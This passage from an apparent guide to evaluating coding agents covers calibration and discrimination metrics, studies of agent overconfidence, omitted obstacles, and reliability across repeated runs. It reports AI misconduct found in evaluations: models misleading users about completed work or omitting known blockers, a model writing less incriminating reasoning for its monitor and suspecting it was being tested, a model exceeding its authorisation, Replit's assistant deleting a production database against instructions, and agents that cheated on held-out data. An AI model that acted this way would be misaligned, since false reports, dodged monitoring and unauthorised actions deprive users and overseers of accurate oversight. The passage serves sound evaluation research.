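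$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\Big|\,\bar{y}_m - \bar{c}_m\,\Big|$$

*Discrimination* is how well the predictions separate solved tasks from failed ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the chance that a random solved task $s$ got a higher prediction than a random failed task $f$, with ties counting as half:

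$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_s > c_f) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_s = c_f)$$

A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The *Brier score* is the average squared distance between prediction and result. It reflects both calibration and discrimination, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Suppose three agents each attempt ten tasks and solve five:

| Agent | Prediction on the solved tasks | Prediction on the failed tasks | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
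|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| B | 90% | 20% | 0.15 | 0.025 | 1 |
| C | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Agent A's predictions are all in one group, which has an average prediction of 0.9 and a solve rate of 0.5, so its calibration error is 0.40. Its squared distances are 0.01 on the solved tasks and 0.81 on the failed ones, which average 0.41. Agent B is off by 0.1 on one half of the tasks and 0.2 on the other, so its calibration error is 0.15. Its squared distances are 0.01 and 0.04, which average 0.025.

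A user of B can accept the five patches rated 90% and focus on the other five, while a user of A has to check all ten. Someone who knows A's record could subtract 40 points from each of its predictions, but they would then match C's, which are perfectly calibrated but don't help the user decide which patches to check.

A low calibration error is even less impressive when the agent nearly always succeeds. In the data behind *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026), agents found the right files on 93.5% of Django tasks and 94.7% of SymPy tasks, so predicting about 94% every time would be almost perfectly calibrated. The paper therefore also reports measures of *selective risk*, the error rate among the answers left after a user discards the least confident ones. If the user discards every answer with confidence below 50%, B's selective risk is zero, while A's and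 C's is still one half.

### Predictions before, during and after a task

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. Each model attempted the tasks. A second agent running the same model, which could read the project's files but couldn't run the code or change anything, then estimated the chance of success.

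Kaddour and colleagues varied what the second agent saw. It got only the task, or the trajectory up to 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through, or the finished patch. In a final version, it had to look for bugs in the patch before giving a number. The table leaves out the predictions made partway through:

| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
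| Overconfidence in points, before the task | 35 | 77 | 37 |
| Overconfidence, reviewing the patch | 39 | 55 | 34 |
| Overconfidence, looking for bugs | 26 | 40 | 20 |
| AUROC, before the task | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC, reviewing the patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Brier score, looking for bugs | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Brier score of always predicting the solve rate | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

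All three models predicted far higher success rates than they achieved. Before the task, Gemini put its chance of success at 99% on average. Across all models and methods, 62% of predictions for failed attempts gave a chance of success of 70% or higher, but only 11% of predictions for successful attempts gave one below 30%.

The last row, which is not from the paper, shows the Brier score from always predicting the model's solve rate $p$, which is $p(1-p)$. All three models got their best Brier scores with the bug-hunting prompt, but even those scores are worse than the constant guess. A user who graded a sample of a model's patches and always predicted the sample's average solve rate would have done better than by asking the model.

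Agents separated successes from failures slightly better when they made their predictions before the task than when they made them after reading the patch. On a task to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser, the agent that saw only the task put the chance of success at 45%. It warned that the right name for the setting might be hard to find without outside documentation. The agent that saw the patch thought the logic looked sound and put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. None of the three differences is statistically significant on its own, and if there were no real effect, all three would point this way about one time in eight.

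The agents usually became less confident as the work went on, but this generally didn't make their predictions better at separating successful runs from failed ones. Claude's average prediction fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, which was 10 points below its actual success rate. This is an exception to the paper's abstract, which describes all the results as overconfident. Claude's confidence fell by 46 points on successful runs and 38 on failed ones, so stopping the runs with the biggest drops would have discarded successful work. GPT's calibration error improved from 0.32 to 0.19 over the same period while its AUROC stayed at 0.53, much like a move from agent A towards agent C. Only Gemini's predictions became better at separating the two kinds of run, with its AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

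Looking for bugs helped more. One failed patch for Open Library, an online book catalogue, added an identifier to the list of fields that the site fetches from its search engine. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of passing. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25%, because it had noticed that a later function drops the new field from the response.

For GPT, though, the bug-hunting prompt lowered predictions by about the same amount on successes (11 points) as on failures (12). A standard statistical correction fitted to known results reduced GPT's calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 with the bug-hunting prompt. But GPT's predictions barely distinguished successes from failures, so the corrected predictions must have been close to 35% for almost every patch. The bug-hunting prompt lowered Gemini's and Claude's predictions more on failures than on successes, but these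 differences could be due to chance. The bug-hunting review cost $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary review.

Asking several models for a second opinion did not protect against overconfidence either. In 87% of cases, the three models agreed before the task on whether the attempt would succeed, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct.

These results come from 2025 models and from reviewers that could read code but not run it. An agent that has just run the project's tests has more evidence than those reviewers did, so its closing message might be better supported.

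Training can improve an agent's predictions about which tasks it will solve. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained agents to forecast their own results. For predictions made just after the first action, before the agent had seen any response, training raised the AUROC from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, depending on the method. But among attempts at the same task, these predictions were no better than chance at separating successes from failures. One cause is that the agent always succeeded or always failed at some training tasks, which taught it to be confident or doubtful about the whole task, whatever it did in a particular attempt. Such an agent could help a user decide which jobs to delegate, but its early predictions wouldn't help the user choose between five attempts at one job.

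*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) uses the model's internal activity, rather than its words, to predict whether a run succeeded. It records this activity each time the agent chooses an action, averages it over the run, and trains a simple classifier on the averages. This requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model don't have.

### When the answer key is wrong

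Kaddour and colleagues used SWE-Bench Pro's tests to decide which attempts had succeeded, and OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken. If the tests reject a correct patch that an agent was 90% sure of, the agent will wrongly look overconfident. Bad tests could therefore explain some of the overconfidence found in the study.

A rough limit on this effect comes from OpenAI's agent-assisted review, in which correct work might have failed on about 23% of the tasks. If each model had really solved all of those tasks and the tests had rejected all of its patches for them, the true solve rates would be 58% for GPT, 45% for Gemini and 50% for Claude. After reading the patches, the models had predicted 73%, 77% and 61%, so even on this very generous assumption they were overconfident by 15, 32 and 11 points. The limit isn't strict, because the 100 sampled tasks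 may have had more faults than average and OpenAI didn't review the tasks that its filter passed.

Wrong answers in the key also make discrimination look worse. Under the same assumption, 23 of GPT's 65 recorded failures would really be successes. A perfect judge of its own patches would rate those 23 as highly as the recorded successes, and its AUROC would be

$$\frac{42}{65} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{23}{65} \approx 0.82$$

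instead of 1. GPT scored 0.58, so bad tests can't be the main reason.

Errors in the answer key can also favour an agent. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, so an agent that calls its patch ready to merge may be more overconfident than it appears from the tests. Evaluators can reduce the problem by telling the agent exactly what it is predicting and by checking by hand the failures where it was most sure it had succeeded. They should also check some of the passes, because checking only failures will find only the grading errors that count against the agent.

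### Claims that the log contradicts

An evaluator can check a claim such as "I ran the full test suite" against the trajectory, without using the hidden tests. Behavioural profiles already record whether an agent stopped without a passing test after its last edit, so the evaluator only has to add whether the agent told the user otherwise.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of this kind, called "Coding Deception", which counts final messages that mislead users about completed actions, available tools, checks or work supposedly still running in the background. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke dishonest reports and left out the standard instructions that its products use to prevent them. The ratio is therefore good evidence that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, but it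 doesn't show how often users will see a false report.

OpenAI also tried to estimate how the models would behave in ordinary work. It took 54,218 tasks from its employees' use of Codex and had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new final turn from the preceding conversation, with a language model simulating the tools' responses. A monitoring model then graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. The low grades cover minor faults, including overstated confidence and exaggerated success. GPT-6 Astra received a grade of 1 or 2 on 13.6% of tasks, compared with 19.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also had fewer flags related to deception and concealed uncertainty.

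Some of this improvement may not be real. The monitor judged misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating there. Astra's reasoning also showed signs that it suspected it was being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model did not accurately disclose its actions in some tests and tended to go beyond what it was authorised to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, named both problems as reasons for the decision. Earlier in September, OpenAI had disclosed six cases of its models hiding mistakes and making up data, as Constantin (2026) reports in *“Not solved”: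 OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*.

Comparing a report with the log won't catch every error. It wouldn't have caught GPT-6 Astra's misreading of an experiment for Epoch, because the mistake was in the conclusion.

### Obstacles left out of the report

Suppose a user asks for a program that totals last year's sales, but the sales file is missing. The agent writes the program, invents a few rows of data to test it, and reports that the program produces correct totals. That report could be true of the invented data, but the user would assume the program had run on the real file.

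To measure how often this happens, an evaluator needs runs in which the agent certainly met an obstacle:

$$\text{omission rate} = \frac{\text{runs in which the agent met the obstacle but did not report it}}{\text{runs in which the agent met the obstacle}}$$

OpenAI's "Broken Search Tool" is a very simple test of such claims. The model gets a task that would normally need a search, but the search tool is unavailable. The test measures how often the model doesn't disclose this in its final message. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra, again without the standard instructions.

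The next release reversed some of that improvement. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The system card's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes, describes both models as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

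OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section titled "Blocker Deception", which suggests an intention to mislead. A model that leaves an obstacle out of its report does misinform the user, but we can't tell why it did so from the omission alone. It may have judged the obstacle unimportant, or learned in training that graders prefer a clean success.

OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions. Someone who runs the same model in a different harness won't get the benefit unless that harness has similar instructions. It would be sensible to ask any agent to list what it could not do or check, and then to test whether it reports a missing file.

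### What users notice

A misleading report would do less harm if users reliably caught the faults themselves. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each did six small programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the supplied checks in two. In the other two, it passed the checks but had a hidden defect, either breaking a less obvious requirement or failing on an unusual input.

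The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent, but they fixed the hidden defect in only 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Their confidence was also nearly useless for telling good work from bad. In the first round of tasks it averaged 4.30 when they had fixed the hidden defect and 4.12 when they had missed it. After seeing how their first three solutions had done, they fixed 51% of the hidden defects in the second round, up from 28%, but their average confidence on these tasks hardly changed.

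Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work was more useful. Sixteen people caught one hidden defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the task where they caught it. These ratings partly reflected what participants did, since they generally spent more time and ran the code more often on tasks where they reported checking more thoroughly than usual. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone on repairing the code.

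Programming skill mattered more than experience with agents. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and the six beginners fixed 17%, while people who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. The groups were small, and all the participants worked on short, unfamiliar pieces of code. A maintainer who knows the project might catch more defects, or might check less carefully after a long series of good patches.

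Seeing a failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came straight after one that had failed its checks, but 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty, but the 1 of 11 figure comes from only six people.

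## Reliability across repeated and altered runs

A programmer who gives an agent the same bug on Monday and again on Thursday may get a working patch one day and a broken one the other. A single benchmark run can't show how likely this is, because it gives each task only one attempt. Suppose two agents both have an average solve rate of 60%. The steady agent always solves the same six tasks in ten and never solves the other four, while the erratic agent has a 60% chance on every task. Over five runs, they look very different:

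| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average solve rate | 60% | 60% |
| Tasks solved at least once (pass@5) | 60% | 99% |
| Tasks solved all five times (pass^5) | 60% | 7.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

An agent's *pass@k* is the share of tasks it solves at least once in $k$ runs, and its *pass^k* is the share it solves in all $k$ runs. The erratic agent, which solves each task with probability 0.6, has an expected pass@5 of $1 - 0.4^5$, or about 99%, and an expected pass^5 of $0.6^5$, or about 7.8%. Pass@k suits a user who can try again and recognise a good result, while pass^k suits one who has to rely on every result, such as a team that runs an agent overnight on each new bug report.

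*Outcome consistency* is the average of $(2p_i-1)^2$ over all tasks, where $p_i$ is the agent's chance of solving task $i$. A task scores 1 if the agent always or never solves it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. For the erratic agent, every task scores $0.2^2$, or 0.04.

In practice, an evaluator doesn't know $p_i$ and has only the results of $n$ runs. Raising the observed success rate to the power $k$ overestimates pass^k on average, because a lucky streak raises the result more than an equally unlucky one lowers it. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, use estimators without this bias. If the agent solved task $i$ in $c_i$ of the $n$ runs, then

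$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\binom{c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ runs that contain only successes. If an agent solved a task in six of ten runs, there are 252 ways to pick five runs, and six of those sets contain only successes. The task's value in the pass^5 average is therefore 6/252, or 2.4%.

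### Four dimensions from safety engineering

Repeating a task under identical conditions covers only part of what people mean by reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked for a fuller account in industries where failures can kill people, including aviation, nuclear power and car-making. The Princeton team found four concerns that kept recurring:

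- *Consistency* means behaving the same way under the same conditions. A nuclear reactor's protection system has to respond in the same way every time.
- *Robustness* means coping with changed conditions. Aviation regulators require tests of sensors in extreme temperatures and turbulence.
- *Predictability* means that people can tell when the system is likely to fail. Nuclear engineers model thousands of possible failures in advance.
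- *Safety* means that failures do limited harm. US aviation rules aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

Engineers traditionally define reliability more narrowly, as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think this definition can't yet apply to AI agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure or what requests an agent will face. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, are stricter and want anyone claiming reliability to specify the failures and operating conditions covered, and to have evidence from the exact configuration in use. By that standard, the Princeton study's comparison of agents on two benchmarks doesn't establish that any of them is reliable in service.

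### How the Princeton study worked

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents attempted two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The team used 165 GAIA questions, which require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a customer and changes bookings in a database. Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions, and then again with altered instructions, tools or data.

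Consistency has three parts. The first is outcome consistency, $C_{\text{out}}$. The team calculated it as defined above, using each task's observed share of successful runs in place of $p_i$.

For *action consistency*, the team compared every pair of runs of the same task in two ways. One uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the measure Oderinwale used to compare agents, to see how far the mix of actions differs. The other counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other, and divides by the length of the longer sequence. In both cases, the score is 1 minus the average difference:

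$$C_{\text{mix}} = 1 - \overline{\text{JSD}}, \qquad C_{\text{order}} = 1 - \overline{d}$$

If one run reads, edits and tests, and another reads, tests and edits, both have the same mix of actions, so $C_{\text{mix}}$ is 1. Making one sequence match the other requires replacing two of its three actions, so $C_{\text{order}}$ is 1/3.

*Cost consistency* compares resources such as money, time and the number of calls to a model. If resource $r$ has mean $\mu_r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$ across runs, and $R$ is the set of resources, then

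$$C_{\text{cost}} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\frac{\sigma_r}{\mu_r}\right)$$

If an agent's costs and running times typically vary by half their average, the agent scores $e^{-0.5}$, or 0.61. Only successful runs count, because otherwise an agent that sometimes failed quickly would seem to have unpredictable costs.

Robustness compares success rates under altered and normal conditions:

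$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{success rate under altered conditions}}{\text{success rate under normal conditions}},\ 1\right)$$

An agent whose success rate falls from 60% to 48% when the wording changes has a robustness of 0.8. The formula uses totals, so an agent that solves a completely different set of tasks after the change can still score 1.

The team altered the conditions in three ways. GPT-4o rewrote the instructions to look like hurried typing, with abbreviations, missing capitals and small mistakes. A program made tool calls fail with time-outs, server errors and similar faults. The third change renamed data fields and reformatted dates and times.

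For predictability, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task, and the team calculated 1 minus the Brier score. For safety, GPT-4o read the trajectories and looked for broken rules, such as changing a booking without the customer's permission. The safety score is

$$S = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \text{average severity of a violation}$$

where a minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1.

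The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because a good average can hide a rare disaster. They mention Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions not to. An agent that did this in 1% of its tasks could still have an excellent average.

Keeping the safety score separate only partly solves the problem, because that score is also an average. An agent with a serious violation in 1% of its tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent with a minor violation in 4%. To tell them apart, a user has to look at the serious violations directly.

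### What the study found

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the scores of the 15 agents, averaged over the two benchmarks:

| Measure | Lowest agent | Highest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Consistency of the mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Consistency of the order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Cost consistency | 0.68 | 0.81 |
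| Robustness to faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed formats | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Calibration (1 minus the calibration error) | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Tasks without a violation | 67% | 99% |

An outcome consistency of 0.87 sounds high, but the scale is generous. With only five runs, even an agent that succeeds half the time on every task would score 0.2 on average, because its runs rarely split evenly. A more intuitive figure is the chance that two runs of the same task have different results. With $K$ runs per task, it is

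$$\frac{1-C_{\text{out}}}{2}\cdot\frac{K}{K-1}$$

When a user repeats a task, the most consistent agent gives a different result 8% of the time, and the least consistent 28% of the time.

An earlier version of the study gave lower figures. *New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about that version, put outcome consistency between 30% and 75%. The formula mistakenly scored a task zero if its five runs disagreed at all, so those figures were the share of tasks with five identical results. Four readers noticed the error, and the team corrected it.

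An agent can score high on consistency and still do poor work, because an agent that fails every time also counts as consistent. On GAIA, the least accurate agent answered 12.9% of the questions correctly, and its outcome consistency in Princeton's table is 0.84. Three agents that answered between 69% and 79% correctly have the same consistency score. Any report of consistency should therefore include the success rate.

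Agents were more consistent in their choice of actions than in the order of those actions. Their costs were harder to predict on GAIA than on τ-bench. No agent scored above 0.77 for cost consistency on GAIA, while at least five scored 0.80 or more on τ-bench, according to Princeton. GPT-5.5's overall consistency, which combines outcomes, actions and costs, was 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models can approach a task in more ways, which is plausible but untested.

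Rewording hurt most agents more than faults or changed formats did. The team finds this surprising, since a crashed server seems like a bigger problem than a missing capital letter. But its fault test looks very mild. The program was set to disrupt 20% of tool calls, but in the published pseudocode it automatically retries each disrupted call up to three times. The retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so all three fail only 10.5% of the time. If the real program worked like this, agents saw a fault in about 2% of their calls, and the high scores are weak evidence of how they would cope with an unreliable server.

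The rewording test is also imperfect, because rewording can change a task's difficulty. In one sample question, the agent must find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewritten version mentions France and Paris, which leaves the agent less to work out. Other rewrites may have made tasks harder by losing a detail. The large differences between agents are still worth taking seriously, because all of them faced this kind of rewriting and the performance of some barely dropped.

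Calibration has improved a lot in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where the most accurate agent had the lowest AUROC, at 0.57, barely better than guessing. Newer models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that over two years, agents became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Part of the contrast arises because robustness, which makes up a third of the overall reliability score, was already near its maximum for most agents and had little room to rise. They also concede that reliability isn't necessarily improving slowly just because accuracy is improving faster.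 If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years, though the researchers expect each further reduction in failures to be harder than the last.

Neither benchmark tests programming, and the team used one harness for each, so the scores may not apply to Claude Code or Codex. The τ-bench results also cover only 26 tasks, because 24 of the original 50 airline tasks had faults such as wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions, according to Princeton. Removing those tasks noticeably improved agents' predictability, as one would expect with a better answer key, but didn't reliably improve their consistency.

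GAIA had leaks like those in coding benchmarks. Agents could open a file that contained the answer or find the answers on public websites. The team blocked both before producing the final results.

### Repeated runs of coding agents

Results on coding benchmarks also vary a lot. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three open models in two harnesses on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They made ten runs at each of two temperatures, for 60,000 runs in total. *Temperature* controls how randomly a model chooses its next word.

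For each combination of model, harness and temperature, the best of the ten solve rates was between 2.2 and 6.0 points above the worst. Developers often announce improvements of two or three points after running each version once. A difference that small could easily be luck, and detecting a real two-point gain takes about nine runs of each agent.

The differences on individual tasks were much larger:

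| Model and harness | Average of single runs | Solved at least once in five | Solved all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

DeepSWE-preview (a model, not Datacurve's benchmark of the same name) falls between the steady and erratic agents. If it had a 34.4% chance of solving each task on any run, it would solve 88% of them at least once in five runs and only 0.5% every time. If it solved the same tasks in every run, both figures would be 34.4%. In practice, it nearly always solves some tasks, nearly always fails many others, and has mixed results on a large group.

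Bjarnason and colleagues infer from this comparison that stronger models are more consistent. In their data, though, the harness appears to matter at least as much. Devstral-2 looked steady in nano-agent but solved only about 35% of tasks in R2E-Gym. At temperature 0, its R2E-Gym result rose by 24.9 points when it had five attempts instead of one, the largest gain of any combination.

A stable total is poor evidence of stable results on each task, because lucky and unlucky results mostly cancel out. If the tasks vary independently, the standard deviation of the solve rate over $N$ tasks is

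$$\sqrt{\frac{1-C}{4N}}$$

where $C$ is the true outcome consistency. On 500 tasks, the standard deviation can't exceed 2.2 points, however erratic the agent is.

A steady average score can hide unstable results. *AgentLens: Production-Assessed Trajectory Reviews* (2026), which is separate from the work on lucky passes, reports a small study of the model GLM-5.1. Across five identical runs, the mean quality score was 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.94. Of the 32 test scenarios, 15 passed every time, one failed every time, and 16 switched between passing and failing. The paper describes the unstable scenarios as a small set, but they are half of the total. However, the study deliberately used a mid-range model that was expected to vary.

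Newer results suggest that consistency remains a problem on harder work. On the three benchmarks of SWE Atlas, Scale Labs found that scores fell by a factor of two to three between tasks solved at least once in three runs and tasks solved every time. *ORAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on operations research, which uses mathematical models for planning problems such as scheduling. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran in Claude Code three times:

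| Difficulty | Tasks | Solved at least once | Solved all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32 | 18 | 7 |
| Medium | 41 | 18 | 6 |
| Hard | 34 | 11 | 1 |

A single lucky run on the hard tasks would make a model look more reliable than it is. But the researchers picked one of the three runs because it resembled their main result, so the runs weren't a random sample.

Some agents vary much less between runs. *Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution* (2026) reports five full runs on SWE-bench Verified with solve rates between 79.6% and 80.6%, a standard deviation of 0.37 points. With only five runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be as high as 1.1 points. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build and extend web applications, ran several closed models three times each. The standard deviation of Claude Fable 5's grade was 0.004, compared with about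 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 were only 0.001 apart in the main results, so those results don't show which is better.

An agent can also score consistently because it fails completely every time. *SWE-NFI* (2026) tests how well agents improve qualities of a program other than its functionality. GPT-4.1 in a minimal harness scored exactly 0.0 in all five runs.

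### Why identical runs differ

Repeated runs of a model can differ even with the temperature set to 0, which should make it choose the most likely next word every time. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how many requests they process together, and a tiny difference can change which word ranks as most likely.

In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, the solve rate varied at least as much at temperature 0 as at the recommended settings. Switching to temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's solve rate in nano-agent from 31.4% to 20.4%, while Devstral-2's hardly changed. Rabanser and colleagues, who used temperature 0 wherever a model allowed it, warn that this may have made their agents look more consistent than they would be in use, though the coding results show no sign of such an effect.

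Once two runs differ by a word, each continues from a different text. Runs usually first differed within the first 1% of the trajectory. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to change how Django's `Paginator` class, which splits long lists into pages, handles loops. The model's reasoning was identical in both runs for 93 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then one run searched the file it expected to contain the class, while the other searched the whole folder. Both found the right file, but the first run inserted its code in the wrong place and caused a syntax error. The second run read more of the code and solved the task.

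Bjarnason and colleagues treat the early difference in wording as the cause of the different results. It may be, but one selected example can't establish that. The model generated many more tokens after token 94, and the first run could have gone wrong at any of them.

### Variation in quality among successful runs

Pass-or-fail results also leave out differences in quality between successful runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) measured these differences in *Identical Runs, Different Results* by repeating one task hundreds of times. The agent gets a working program that trains a model to predict which US flights will leave at least 15 minutes late, and has to improve the model's predictions. The score is the AUROC on a million flights that the agent never sees. The original program scores 0.7148.

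In the main experiment, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested three harnesses with two open models, running each combination 52 times. Every run that followed the rules improved on the original program, so a pass-or-fail test would have shown no difference between them. But the size of the improvement varied a lot. Runs of the same combination typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, while the averages of the best and worst combinations differed by only 0.0095.

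Small comparisons were unreliable. In comparisons of two harnesses using the same model, with three runs of each, the harness with the lower true average came out ahead 28–44% of the time. Switching from GLM-5.3 Flash to the larger GLM-5.3 raised the average score by 0.0091, an improvement that was clear across 52 runs per harness. But someone who ran each model once would have preferred the smaller one 28% of the time.

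The study's main limit is that it examined only one machine-learning task, though in depth, so we can't use it to estimate how much agents vary on ordinary bug fixes. The results also depended on the test data. On flights from the following year, the programs kept only a third of their improvement, and the spread between runs halved.

### Whether a capable agent needs separate reliability tests

Rabanser and colleagues answer two objections to measuring reliability separately from capability. One is that capable models will become reliable anyway, because an agent that solves every task is perfectly consistent and can be fully confident without being wrong. They reply that agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. For unsupervised, high-stakes work, they think an agent would need a success rate between 99.9% and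 99.999% before its remaining failures stopped mattering.

The objection is stronger for outcome consistency than this reply suggests. If an agent's average success rate is $\bar p$, its outcome consistency can't be lower than $(2\bar p-1)^2$, and its pass^5 can't be lower than $\bar p^5$:

| Average success rate | Lowest possible outcome consistency | Lowest possible pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 | 7.8% |
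| 90% | 0.64 | 59% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 95% |

Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of SWE-Bench Pro V2, so repeating that benchmark can reveal very little about its consistency. It may still be erratic on harder jobs, which people tend to give to better models. A high success rate under normal conditions also doesn't guarantee that an agent will handle reworded requests well or that its rare failures will do little harm. An accurate agent may also be poor at discrimination, which means telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In the Princeton results, the most accurate agent on GAIA was the worst at this.

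The other objection is that people sometimes want variation. Someone who asks for ten ideas wants them to differ, and an agent that can try a different approach may get past an obstacle that would stop a more rigid one. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and suggest that users leave out any measure that conflicts with their goals. For most programming, consistency in the order in which an agent reads files and runs searches is an obvious one to leave out, unless somebody has to audit the process.

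Variation between runs can also be useful, if the user can recognise the best result. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated what would happen if a user made several attempts, rejected any that broke the rules, and kept the one that did best on a separate set of flights. The median score was 0.7412 with one attempt, 0.7493 with three and 0.7548 with ten. Making more attempts mainly protected the user against a bad run. Between one attempt and ten, the 5th-percentile score rose by 0.0240, about three times as much as the 95th-percentile score.

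Few programming tasks offer such a good way to choose among runs. The runs ranked almost identically on the two sets of flights, but maintainers might still reject a patch that passes their project's tests. Without a trustworthy check, someone who runs an erratic agent several times has no good way to choose among its patches.

Choosing by score also favours runs that break the rules. Ten of the 312 runs in the main experiment did so, for instance by training on data meant only for checking the program, and those ten included the seven highest-scoring runs. At that rate, a user who made ten attempts and kept the highest-scoring one would get a rule-breaking program about one time in five.

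## Human reviewers and model judges

A script can count test commands or compare two runs, but it can't determine whether a 400-line patch is bloated, because that depends on the request. Renaming a function that 60 files call may take at least 400 lines, while 40 lines is too many for correcting an error message. A count of repeated file reads is just as ambiguous. To settle such questions, a person or a model judge has to read the request, the patch and the trajectory together, and an evaluator needs to know how often each gets it wrong.

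### A rubric for "stayed within the request"

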